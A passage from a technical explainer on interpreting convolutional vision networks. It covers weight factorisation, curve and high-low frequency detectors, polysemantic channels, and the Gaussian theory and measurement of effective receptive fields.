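Without the restriction, one factor would reproduce this table exactly, with channel strengths (2, 1, −2, −1) and pattern (1, 0, −1). But that factor combines fine texture with "minus blur", which is hard to picture. One-sided NMF needs two factors, one containing stripes and dots with the pattern (1, 0, −1) and the other containing blur and plain surface with the pattern (−1, 0, 1). Each factor groups similar channels, and feature visualisation can give each group its own label.

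"High-Low Frequency Detectors" describes nearly this arrangement in mixed3a. Fifteen of the layer's channels respond to fine texture (high spatial frequency) on one side and smooth or blurred areas (low frequency) on the other, each in its own orientation. Such transitions often occur where a sharp object stands in front of an out-of-focus background. Applying one-sided NMF to six of these detectors gave one factor for high frequency and one for low frequency, with nearly mirror-image spatial patterns. In a test of these labels with artificial wave patterns, the factors' responses depended mainly on the fineness of the waves, and little on their direction.

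The two neat factors might come from the architecture, because the bottleneck below mixed3a squeezes its input into a few channels and so already has something like a factorisation built in. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges this, but reports similar factors in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNet-50, some of which lack that bottleneck.

There is also some evidence from biology. Olah and colleagues mentioned in 2020 that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might turn up in brains. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, trained convolutional networks to predict recorded responses of mouse neurons. They used the networks to generate varied images that should excite each neuron, then showed those images to the mice. Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts.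 They responded to different crops of a high-frequency texture in one part but needed a fixed low-frequency pattern in the other. These neurons only partly resemble the frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which do not need a fixed pattern on the low-frequency side.

Factorisation also has drawbacks. A factor can mix unrelated channels, just as a single channel can respond to unrelated things. ReLU acts on channels, not factors, so there is no simple way to say when a factor is on. If each unit has its own set of factors, one has to translate the results back into channels to combine them into a single account of the network.

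### Curve detectors as a test

If we can read a network's weights, we should be able to write new weights that do the same job. "Curve Circuits" tests this on the curve detectors, ten channels in mixed3b that respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2020) begins by establishing what the trained units do. One unit, mixed3b 379, is active in just 11% of cases across the ImageNet images. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the unit's responses. From these labels, they estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's average output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is a plausible but convenient explanation. Drawn curves gave cleaner results. The best ones raised the unit's response up to 24 standard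 deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. However, tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations.

The weights show how the network assembles these detectors. Striped edge filters in the lowest layers feed detectors for short lines and small curves in conv2d2 and mixed3a, which in turn feed the curve detectors in mixed3b through 5×5 kernels. These kernels are composed weights, since the curve detectors sit behind a bottleneck. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc. At each point on the arc, the later detector takes input from a smaller curve that runs in the arc's direction at that point. Early curve detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation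 of the later detector, so understanding one detector explains much of how the other nine work.

The authors set every weight in the replacement by hand from their understanding of this scheme. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of channels over five layers, with curve detectors at the top. The network has around 50,000 parameters but far fewer separate ideas, because much of it repeats across orientations. It covers only shapes and, unlike the trained network, does not cope well with changes of colour and texture.

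In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) compared the handwritten and trained detectors on drawn curves and found that the handwritten ones "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the scheme they read from the weights is enough to detect clean curves, but weaker evidence that the trained detectors contain nothing else, because drawn curves lack most of what a photograph contains. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

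Another way to test a channel's label is to edit the trained network. InceptionV1 has separate channels for animal heads facing left and right. When Olah's group removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as expected if the label was correct.

Something like the curve scheme also exists outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. In all three, detectors for lines at different angles combine to form curve detectors.

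### Channels with several meanings

Reading composed weights depends on labeling the channels, and many channels have no single label. Olah and colleagues call such channels polysemantic, and describe one in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five, one weight stands for 25 connections that cannot be told apart. They suspected that the network spreads features over many channels so that it can represent more features than it has channels, which they call superposition. In one case, a clean car detector in mixed4c feeds a layer where the car signal is spread over channels that mainly detect dogs.

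Later work has corrected the channel-by-channel picture, even for the curve detectors. Their preferred orientations had left gaps, which Cammarata and colleagues attributed partly to "double curve" detectors, channels that respond to two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the same layers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list x of all channel values at one position as

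x ≈ b + Σ f(i) · d(i)

where b is a constant list, each d(i) is a fixed combination of channels, and training keeps most of the strengths f(i) at zero for any one input. In mixed3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many combinations as there are channels in the branch. Some of them were curve detectors that filled the gaps. A double curve channel separated mainly into two single curve detectors and a remaining double one, which weakened when Gorton increased the pressure towards zero. The boundary detector mixed3b 376, which prefers fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic count.

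Two later studies offer similar evidence. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of superposition across layers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generates sets of images for 100 random channels and 100 random autoencoder features, and concludes that single channels are unreliable objects of study.

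Even with better labels, weights can be hard to read. According to a preliminary note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2025), if two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too. This produces "interference weights", connections that exist only because features share channels. A 2026 note in the same thread gives an example from a small language model that completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN" the correct ending is "E", but on the direct path from "IN" to the output, the largest weight is to "utions". Picking out the largest weights, the usual first step with InceptionV1, would be misleading here.

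Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, measured the problem in vision transformers. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature writes to several later layers, and computed the weight between two features by summing all the linear paths from one to the other. Like composed weights, these numbers do not depend on the image. Many large weights connected features that are rarely active together, so they multiplied each weight by how often both features are active together. They then replaced the ten most important features for a class with their average values and measured accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes. A larger drop in accuracy means the method is better at identifying the features that matter.

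| Network | Unaltered | Random features | Largest weights | Most often active together | Weight × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Weights alone did better than chance, but weights combined with activity data did much better, at least in CLIP and the supervised network. We can't assume the same numbers hold for InceptionV1, which has a different architecture. Still, they are a reason to report composed weights along with which units are active together.

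### When contributions cancel

Composed weights can also fail when every label is right. The main example in *Visualizing Weights* is mixed3b 345, which responds to vertical boundaries between objects. One of its cues is a change from fine to smooth texture, which it receives from the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. Either side can be the fine one, because the unit has strong positive weights to detectors for fine texture on the left and to detectors for fine texture on the right.

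Composing one layer further gives the weights from a conv2d2 channel for fine texture to mixed3b 345. On the left side of the field, this channel excites the fine-on-the-left detectors and inhibits the fine-on-the-right ones. Both kinds of detector excite mixed3b 345, so the two routes contribute products of similar size but opposite sign, which nearly cancel. On the right side, the signs swap and the products again nearly cancel. The composed weights therefore make fine texture appear to have no effect on mixed3b 345, although it helps drive the unit. In the real network the routes do not cancel, because ReLU sets the inhibited detector's output to zero, so it subtracts nothing from the excited detector's contribution.

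Voss and colleagues show this for the channel conv2d2 89. It strongly influences individual high-low frequency detectors, but the influence cancels out in the composed weights to mixed3b 345. A researcher who saw only the composed weights could not tell the cancelled connection from a missing one. Factorising the weights from mixed3a does not help either, because both kinds of detector have similar weights to the boundary unit and so end up in the same factor.

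Checking the intermediate layer exposes the problem in this case, but the number of routes grows quickly with depth. Adding up positive and negative contributions separately is a partial safeguard. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions treating the two separately when it approximates connections across layers. For mixed3b 345, separate sums over the routes would give two large totals instead of one near zero. These totals would show that contributions had cancelled, but not which images activate which route.

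Voss and colleagues propose three further remedies. The first is to search for the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units, which describes the best case for excitation. The second is to take the gradient for a particular image with the ReLUs left in place, so that only the detectors active for that image contribute. The third is to collect such gradients over many images and factorise them to find the main cases. For mixed3b 345, this would ideally give one case with fine texture on the left and another with fine texture on the right.

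They left all three to a future article, which does not seem to have appeared. The gradient for a particular image is the easiest of the three to compute, and other researchers use it widely. Chen and colleagues, for example, multiply a feature's activity by the gradient of a later feature with respect to that activity, which gives a separate diagram of connections for each image. However, they then sum each connection over all positions in the image, so effects of opposite sign could cancel again. Nobody seems to have tried the best-case search or the factorised gradients on mixed3b 345.

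A more radical solution is to replace ReLU with bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of inputs together. A table of weights for pairs of inputs then describes each output exactly. *Bilinear Decomposition* presents patterns for handwritten digits calculated from such a network's weights alone. This avoids the approximation, but only for networks trained with bilinear layers from the start.

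## Why influence concentrates at the centre of the receptive field

In a deep stack of small kernels, the pixels near the centre of a unit's theoretical receptive field affect it far more than those near the edge, and most of the outer field has almost no effect. Luo and colleagues proved that, for networks with equal or random weights, influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian (a bell curve) whose width grows only as the square root of the depth. This narrow spread is a concern for tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene, where each output may need to take in a large part of the image.

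They measure the influence of pixel (i, j) on the central output unit y(0, 0) by the derivative

∂y(0, 0) / ∂x(i, j)

which is the rate at which the unit's value changes when the pixel changes slightly. To get it for all pixels at once, one places a gradient of 1 at the centre of the output map and 0 everywhere else, then backpropagates to the image. In a linear network, the result is the ungated composed kernel. With ReLU it depends on the image, so Luo and colleagues average over inputs.

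### Counting paths

The simplest case is a stack of 3-wide layers in one dimension, with one channel, stride 1, no ReLU and every weight equal to 1. Each path from a pixel to the output unit then adds exactly 1 to the derivative, so a pixel's influence is the number of paths that start from it. The counts for the first three depths are:

- one layer: 1, 1, 1
- two layers: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
- three layers: 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

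With three layers, a path from the edge pixel has to move inwards at every layer, so there is only one. There are seven paths from the centre pixel. One goes straight up, and the other six each take one step left, one step right and one straight step, in different orders.

In two dimensions, a 3×3 kernel of ones is the outer product of a column of ones and a row of ones, so the number of paths from each pixel is the product of its horizontal and vertical counts. The centre of the 7×7 field has 49 paths and each corner has 1. The central 3×3 block has (6 + 7 + 6)² = 361 of the 729 paths, so less than a fifth of the pixels carry about half the total weight.

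In the polynomial notation for composed kernels, the path counts for n layers of 3-wide kernels are the coefficients of (1 + z + z²)^n. For 2-wide kernels, they are the coefficients of (1 + z)^n, which form the rows of Pascal's triangle. Luo and colleagues reach the same result through the Fourier transform, which turns n successive convolutions into an nth power. The imbalance between centre and edge grows quickly with depth. After twenty 3-wide layers, an edge pixel still has only one path to the output, while the centre pixel has 377,379,369.

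### The Gaussian and its width

Dividing the counts by their total turns them into probabilities. Suppose someone picks a path at random by starting at the output and choosing one of the k kernel positions at each layer with equal chance. The pixel where the path ends is then the sum of n independent random steps. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of such a sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows. One step has variance (k² − 1)/12, and the variances of independent steps add, so the standard deviation of the influence is

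σ = sqrt(n · (k² − 1) / 12)

The same argument works for unequal weights w(m), as long as none is negative and they sum to 1. The weights are then the probabilities of the steps, and

σ² = n · (Σ m² · w(m) − (Σ m · w(m))²)

The theoretical field grows in proportion to n, but σ grows only as the square root of n. For 3-wide kernels with equal weights, at the four depths that Luo and colleagues show on their conference poster, the figures are:

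| Layers | Theoretical width | Standard deviation | Width of ±2 standard deviations | Share of theoretical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.83 | 7.3 | 66% |
| 10 | 21 | 2.58 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.65 | 14.6 | 36% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.16 | 20.7 | 26% |

At 20 layers in two dimensions, a central square of 15×15 pixels covers 13% of the field and holds about 92% of the weight. Doubling the kernel size roughly doubles σ, but doubling σ by adding depth takes four times as many layers.

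Luo and colleagues warn that their theorem concerns cumulative totals, so the influence of a single pixel could still deviate from the curve. For non-negative kernels, the local central limit theorem mostly resolves this problem because it gives convergence at every point under mild conditions (Diaconis and Saloff-Coste, 2012, *Convolution powers of complex functions on Z*). The fit is decent even at three layers, where the Gaussian predicts 7.6, 5.9, 2.8 and 0.8 paths from the centre outwards and the true counts are 7, 6, 3 and 1.

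### Random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers with mean zero. Averaged over many such networks, the derivative at every pixel is therefore zero, and the mean shows nothing about where influence lies. Luo and colleagues look at the variance instead. Let C be the variance of each weight and g(i, p) the gradient at position i of layer p. The gradient one layer down is a sum of products of weights and gradients. If the two are independent, the variances add:

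Var[g(i, p − 1)] = C · Σ Var[g(i + a, p)], over the k kernel positions a

Apart from the factor C, this is the rule for a kernel of ones. After three 3-wide layers, the variances across the field are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, each multiplied by C³.

Luo and colleagues assert, without showing it, that their argument extends to several channels, and one of the conference reviewers doubted this. It does extend, at least for independent weights, because paths through different hidden channels then contribute uncorrelated terms, so having m hidden channels multiplies the variance by m. Donier (2019), in *Capacity allocation through neural network layers*, also recovers the size of the effective field, using a different method. He tracks how a model's free parameters divide among its inputs and finds that the shares pass down in proportion to squared weights. In the limit of many residual layers,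 he gets a diffusion equation, the kind that describes how heat spreads.

The typical size of a gradient is the square root of its variance, and the square root of a Gaussian is a Gaussian √2 times wider. For the 20-layer stack, this gives a standard deviation of 5.2 pixels instead of 3.65. Both widths grow at the same rate with depth, but anyone comparing widths has to state whether they are using the variance or the typical size. Another reviewer asked whether the paper's pictures of random networks show variances, and the published version still doesn't make this clear.

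The Gaussian also describes an average over many random networks. In a single network, the gradient at each pixel is one random draw, so the pattern of gradients can be ragged and lopsided.

### ReLU gates

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each unit by 1 if the unit's gate is on and by 0 if it is off. Luo and colleagues assume that each gate is on half the time and is independent of the weights and of the gradient from the layer above. Each layer then multiplies the variance by one more constant, the mean of the squared gate, so the shape remains Gaussian.

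The paper gives this factor as 1/4, but it should be 1/2. A gate's value is either 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change it, and a gate that is on half the time has a mean square of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the analysis of initial weights that Luo and colleagues follow, has the correct value. The error doesn't affect the distribution within the field, because the factor is the same for every pixel. But over 20 layers it changes the overall variance by a factor of about a million, so 1/4 is unsuitable for choosing initial weights.

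In *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) make a similar slip for dropout, a training technique that sets each unit to zero with some probability r. They multiply the variance by (1 − r)² per layer, but the correct factor is the mean square of the dropout mask, 1 − r. This slip also leaves the shape of the effective receptive field unchanged.

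Independence is a more serious assumption, because the weights that carry the gradient down through a unit also help determine whether its gate is on. The assumption does little harm in a freshly initialised network. Reversing the signs of all the weights that feed a unit without a bias flips its gate but leaves the squared weights unchanged, and if the weights come from a symmetric distribution, both sets of signs are equally likely. On average, the gate therefore halves the squared weights, just as an independent gate would, though training breaks the symmetry that this reasoning depends on. *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that, at initialisation and given the values in the layer below, the gates of a layer are also independent of one another and on with probability one half. Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation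 of Xavier and He's Initialization*, calls the original scaling argument heuristic and gives a full proof.

### Tests on artificial networks

Luo and colleagues checked the theory on stacks of 3×3 layers with random inputs. They measured the size of the effective field as the square root of the number of pixels whose influence exceeded 4.55% of the value at the centre. They describe this as a cut-off at two standard deviations, but a Gaussian falls to 13.5% of its peak at two standard deviations and to 4.55% at about 2.5. The choice of cut-off affects the measured sizes but not their growth rate.

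On a plot of log size against log depth, square-root growth appears as a line with slope 0.5. The fitted slope was 0.56, so doubling the depth widened the field by 47% instead of the predicted 41%. For the ratio of effective to theoretical width, the fitted slope was −0.43 instead of the predicted −0.5. The two fits amount to one measurement, because dividing by a width that grows in proportion to depth lowers the slope by 1, and the fitted slopes differ by 0.99. They support growth close to a square root, but slightly faster over the depths tested.

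The evidence for the Gaussian shape is weaker. Luo and colleagues report perfect Gaussians for linear networks and near-Gaussians with ReLU, but they judged this from pictures, and several reviewers asked for a measure of fit. With ReLU, the averages over 20 runs looked rougher, partly because the central output unit often outputs zero and then passes no gradient to any pixel. Averaging over 100 runs, with new weights and inputs each time, gave smoother results.

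In untrained networks, using natural images as input probably wouldn't change the concentration of influence near the centre much. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) studies models that predict a function from a few of its points, and finds that before training, this concentration is almost the same whatever the input distribution.

### Strides and dilation

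If a layer's kernel positions lie d pixels apart in the image, its random step is d times longer and its variance d² times larger. With equal weights, the total is

σ² = Σ d(l)² · (k(l)² − 1) / 12, over all layers l

A few layers with long steps can therefore affect the size of the effective field more than many layers with short steps. Luo and colleagues started from a stack of 15 ordinary convolution layers and replaced three of them, in one version with stride-2 layers and in another with dilated layers (factors 2, 4 and 8). Both changes enlarged the effective field considerably. The dilated version's field was rectangular instead of round.

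If every layer subsamples, adding layers does not make the influence Gaussian. The supplement, which treats subsampling as a form of dilation, says instead that many more layers are needed before the influence looks Gaussian. But the central limit theorem requires that no single step dominates the sum, and with 3-wide kernels at stride 2 in every layer, the top layer always contributes about three quarters of the variance. The Kronecker case, where the stride equals the kernel size, is more extreme because each pixel has exactly one path to the unit. With equal weights, the influence is then uniform across the whole field at any depth.

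In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) illustrate two cases with constant kernels. At stride 1, a single bright pixel spreads into a Gaussian that widens from layer to layer. With 2-wide kernels at stride 2, a unit in layer k counts the bright pixels in a block of width 2^k, so each pixel in the block has equal influence. Influence concentrates at the centre when many layers work at the same scale, so depth alone is not enough.

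The digit classifier has too few layers for influence to concentrate much at the centre. With equal weights and average pooling, the first convolution contributes a variance of 2, the pooling layer 0.25, and the second convolution, whose positions lie 2 pixels apart, 8. These sum to 10.25, so σ = 3.2 in a field 14 pixels wide, compared with 4.0 for a flat distribution.

### Skip connections

In a ResNet with D blocks of q convolution layers each, a path can go through or around the convolutions at every block, so there are 2^D paths. A path that skips d blocks behaves like a plain stack of (D − d)q layers and has its own Gaussian. Luo and colleagues describe the effective field as the sum of these Gaussians, weighted by binomial coefficients. The most common paths go through half the blocks, so their Gaussians are 1/√2 as wide as the longest path's.

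They give no formula for the width of the sum, but one follows if all the routes count equally. The variance of a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre is the average of their variances, and the average route has Dq/2 layers. The sum therefore has the same standard deviation as a plain stack with half as many layers.

Whether the routes count equally depends on the initial weights. According to *Deep Residual Networks and Weight Initialization* (2017), each one-layer ReLU block multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + n · Var[w]/2, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. The 1 comes from the skip connection and the other term from the layer, so the two are equal only if n · Var[w] = 2. The paper recommends making Var[w] smaller as the network gets deeper, by setting it to c/(nL) for L layers and a constant c. If this carries over to convolutions, the average route passes through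 about c/2 layers whatever the depth, and the effective field of a newly initialised network stops growing as layers are added.

### Attempts to widen the field

Luo and colleagues call the concentration "Gaussian damage" and propose to reduce it by initialising each kernel with smaller weights at the centre and larger ones towards the outside. The variance is largest when all the weight is on the four corners of the kernel. For a 3×3 kernel, this raises the variance per layer from 2/3 to 1 in each direction, which widens the Gaussian by 22%. It also leaves gaps, because paths can reach only every second row and column. Luo and colleagues found that so many zeros slow learning, and that a milder version usually works better.

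They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier (small photographs in ten classes) with this initialisation and several random seeds. Training was 30% faster than with standard initial weights in a few cases, but the benefit was not always significant. The square-root law holds for any non-negative kernel weights repeated from layer to layer. They therefore expect changes to the architecture, such as dilation or sparse connections that do not follow a grid, to help more. Later designs often use larger kernels, and *UniConvNet* (2025) is designed to widen the field while keeping its Gaussian shape.

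### Trained networks

Luo and colleagues also measured the effective receptive fields of two ResNets before and after training. The first classified CIFAR-10 images with 17 residual blocks and no subsampling, and reached 89% accuracy. Its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels, more than twice as wide as the 32×32 images. If each block holds two 3×3 layers and all routes through the network count equally, the gradient variance before training should spread across the input with a standard deviation of only 3.4 pixels. The effective field grew markedly during training but still didn't fill the image.

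The second network labelled the pixels of street scenes from the CamVid dataset. It had 16 residual blocks, four subsampling steps and a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. Its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels at the start of training and almost 150 at the end. If the effective field is treated as a disc, it grew from about 3% to 7% of the theoretical area.

Luo and colleagues suggest that standard initial weights give networks a bad starting bias, which training has to undo. Their measurements don't establish this. One reviewer pointed out that the effective receptive field may have to grow for the network to improve, and that comparing different initialisations would have been a better test. Another asked for a test on a network without skip connections. In a ResNet, the field can grow because the convolutions gain weight relative to the skip connections. If the two start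 with equal weight, this alone could widen the field by a factor of up to 1.4, close to the 1.5 seen on CamVid.

A small effective field can also be useful. Even when every unit's theoretical field covers the whole image, as in the last map of ResNet-50, each unit depends mainly on its own part of the image because influence is concentrated there. Luo and colleagues infer that high layers may retain more information about position than previously assumed. They also compare the decline in influence away from the centre to the fovea, the small central part of the retina responsible for detailed vision, though a reviewer found this link far from obvious.

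### Kernels with negative weights

The proof covers linear networks that repeat one non-negative kernel, and networks whose weights are random and independent. It also works when the layers differ, provided that no small group of them dominates the variance. Trained kernels fit neither case, because many of their weights are negative and the weights depend on each other.

Training moves some kernels towards equal weights. Tomasini and colleagues compared the kernels of VGG11, a photograph classifier with eight convolution layers, before and after training. On CIFAR-10, the kernels in layers 2 to 6 became smoother, meaning that neighbouring weights became more alike. On ImageNet, this happened in every layer except the first. This smoothing alone would make the field narrower, because the size of the gradient has standard deviation σ with constant kernels, whereas its typical size has standard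 deviation √2 · σ with random weights. Smoothing therefore does not explain why the field grows in training.

Luo and colleagues left negative weights to future work, but added that their conclusions seemed to hold reasonably well in practice. An edge detector such as (1, 0, −1) falls outside the theorem because its weights sum to zero and cannot be treated as probabilities. Composing three such layers gives the kernel (1, 0, −3, 0, 3, 0, −1). The absolute values of the nonzero weights are binomial coefficients, which still approach a Gaussian as layers are added, but the signs alternate.

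Other kernels do not follow the square-root law. Diaconis and Saloff-Coste discuss (−1, 4, 3, 4, −1)/9, whose weights sum to 1. With this kernel, influence spreads as the fourth root of the number of layers, although the variance formula gives (4 + 4 − 4 − 4)/9 = 0, which would mean no spread. The limiting curve crosses zero infinitely often, so it is not a Gaussian. With (1, 2, 3, −1)/5, an instance of another of their examples, influence spreads as the cube root and approaches a lopsided curve, the Airy function. Both kernels concentrate influence more than the Gaussian theory would suggest for their size.

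Randles and Saloff-Coste (2012) found the possible limits for every finite kernel applied repeatedly in one dimension, in *On the convolution powers of complex functions on Z*. Mathematicians know much less about two dimensions, the case that applies to images, according to *Local Limit Theorems for Complex Functions on Z^d* (2022). *Generalized Gaussian Estimates and Local Limit Theorems for Discrete Convolution Powers* (2026) extends the results to certain kernels in any number of dimensions. All these theorems cover repeated use of a single kernel, while a trained network has different kernels in every layer and gates that depend on the image.

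## Measuring effective receptive fields in trained networks

The Gaussian theory covers networks with equal or random weights. In a trained network, one has to measure how strongly each pixel affects a unit. The usual method computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel. Another covers parts of the image and records how the activation changes. Both methods involve choices that can change the measured width of the effective receptive field by a factor of two or three.

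### The gradient method

A typical measurement has six steps:

1. Choose a layer and the unit position at the centre of its map, so that as little as possible of the field lies outside the image.
2. Choose one channel at that position, or average all of them, to get a single number F.
3. Run an image through the network, set the gradient of F to 1 and backpropagate to the pixels.
4. Average over the colour channels, so that each pixel has one gradient g.
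5. Repeat for many images and average g, or a function of g such as its absolute value.
6. Reduce the resulting map to a width, by fitting a Gaussian or counting the pixels above a threshold.

Terms with opposite signs can cancel in steps 2, 4 and 5. *Effective Receptive Field Ordering Matters for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids cancellation between channels by defining influence as the sum of the absolute derivatives of all channels. Taken literally, this definition requires a separate backward pass for each channel.

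For step 5, there are four common options. Three made-up pixels show how they differ:

| Gradient of the pixel | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Squared mean | Positive-only mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on half the images, −2 on the rest | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| +1 on every image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 on every image | −3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The signed mean misses the first pixel, and the positive-only mean misses the third. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses the positive-only mean, which sets negative gradients to zero for each image before averaging. Its maps therefore don't show regions that only inhibit the unit. Since |g| = 2 · max(g, 0) − g, the absolute mean is twice the positive-only mean minus the signed mean. The absolute and positive-only maps have the same shape if positive and negative gradients balance at every pixel. Squaring gives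 more weight to pixels with larger values and makes a Gaussian map narrower by a factor of √2.

### From a map to a width

For a round Gaussian map with standard deviation σ, the height at distance r from the centre is exp(−r²/2σ²) of the peak. The share of total influence that lies beyond r is the same number, so the pixels above 1% of the peak hold 99% of the influence. This makes it easy to convert between definitions:

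| Edge of the field | Diameter | Share of influence inside |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation from the centre | 2.0σ | 39% |
| Half the peak height | 2.4σ | 50% |
| 4.55% of the peak | 5.0σ | 95.45% |
| 1% of the peak | 6.1σ | 99% |

Luo and colleagues used the cut-off in the third row. They may have called it two standard deviations because 95.45% of a one-dimensional Gaussian lies within that distance of its mean.

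The conversions fail for maps that are not Gaussian. A threshold also depends on the single strongest pixel, while a fit smooths out such details and can hide them.

### Which weights and which images

Measuring the same network with random weights shows the effect of the architecture alone. The choice of images makes little difference for an untrained network, but in a trained network the images determine which gates are on. Measuring with noise would average over inputs unlike the training data, with combinations of active gates that photographs rarely produce.

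Kim and colleagues measured the effective receptive fields of nine ImageNet classifiers on photographs of birds. They then trained the networks further on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and measured them again. The field's standard deviation fell from 96 to 78 pixels for ResNet-34 and from 78 to 65 pixels for ResNeXt-101, a variant of ResNet. The weights had changed between the measurements, and apparently the test images had too, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

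### Covering parts of the image

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) measured receptive fields without gradients, two years before Luo and colleagues published their theory. It compared two networks with the same AlexNet-style architecture, one that sorted scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, into 205 categories and one that classified ImageNet photographs.

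For each unit, they picked the images that excited it most from a set of 200,000. They covered an 11×11 patch of the image with random pixels, recorded how much the unit's response changed, and moved the patch by three pixels. This took about 5,000 altered copies per image. The changes form a discrepancy map. Zhou and colleagues shifted each map so that the position of the strongest response lay at the centre, then averaged the maps. The widths, in pixels, were:

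| Layer | Theoretical | Scene classifier | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At the last pooling layer, the measured field covers about 14% of the theoretical area. The two networks' average widths differ by less than 2 pixels in every layer despite their different training data, which suggests that the architecture largely determines these widths. Individual units vary much more, with a reported spread of about 20 pixels in either direction at the last layer, so the average width describes the layer better than it does any one unit.

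*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) describes a variant for object detectors that sums the absolute changes over a channel's whole feature map at each patch position. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative changes from cancelling. The sum shows which parts of the image affect the channel as a whole, but it doesn't measure the extent of a single unit's effective receptive field.

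### When the two methods disagree

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it can miss influence that a patch, which makes a large change, can reveal. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 5) and both pixels have the value 2. The sum is −1, so the gate is off and both gradients are zero. Raising x1 to 6 switches the gate on and gives an output of 3. A patch with bright pixels would reveal this influence, but a black patch would not, because it lowers the sum further. Averaging gradients over many images helps, since a gate that is off for one image may be on for another.

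Max pooling can produce the opposite error. If a block contains 5 and 4.9, the gradient passes entirely through the 5. Covering the part of the input that produced the 5 lowers the output by only 0.1, because the maximum becomes 4.9. Covering the part that produced the 4.9 changes nothing, and covering both could remove the whole response. Small patches therefore understate the importance of redundant evidence.

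The methods can disagree even in a linear network. If u(m) are the composed weights, covering a patch with new values v(m) changes the unit by

Σ u(m) · (v(m) − x(m)), over the pixels m in the patch

The change depends on the image and the patch's contents as well as the weights. For example, replacing a uniform grey area with uniform black does not affect an edge detector whose whole kernel lies inside the patch, even though its gradients there are nonzero. Random patches, as in Zhou and colleagues' method, avoid this particular failure.

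Zhou and colleagues also used only images that strongly excited the unit, while most gradient studies average over all images, so a difference between their results may come from the images rather than the method. Gradients take far less computation, with one forward and one backward pass instead of thousands of forward passes.

### The dead pixel test

Kim and colleagues noticed that their positive-gradient maps only roughly matched a Gaussian, with a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels inside the bell shape. The same pattern appeared when they took gradients of the network's final output, a method they call the dead pixel test. Some pixels had little influence on the output whatever the image, even when pixels next to them had a strong influence.

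The cause is odd kernel sizes with stride 2. When a 3-wide kernel moves along a row two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two neighbouring kernel positions, and the pixels between them fall under only one. In two dimensions, a pixel can have four, two or one connections to the layer above. A 1×1 kernel with stride 2, which ResNets use in some skip connections, covers only one pixel in four.

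Composed kernels also show the imbalance. Two 3-wide kernels of ones, the lower one with stride 2, compose to (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). With 4-wide kernels the result is (1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1), which does not alternate. In general, pixels away from the border get equal numbers of connections when the stride divides the kernel size.

Kim and colleagues added a row and a column of zeros to the relevant kernels to remove the checkerboard from trained networks. The zeros leave the network's function unchanged at first, but further training can adjust them. The checkerboard disappeared, but mean accuracy on Caltech-101 over three runs fell by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points in three large networks.

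Kim and colleagues conjecture that weak pixels act like dropout, keeping the network from relying on every detail. Another possible reason is that the enlarged kernels have more weights to fit on a small dataset.

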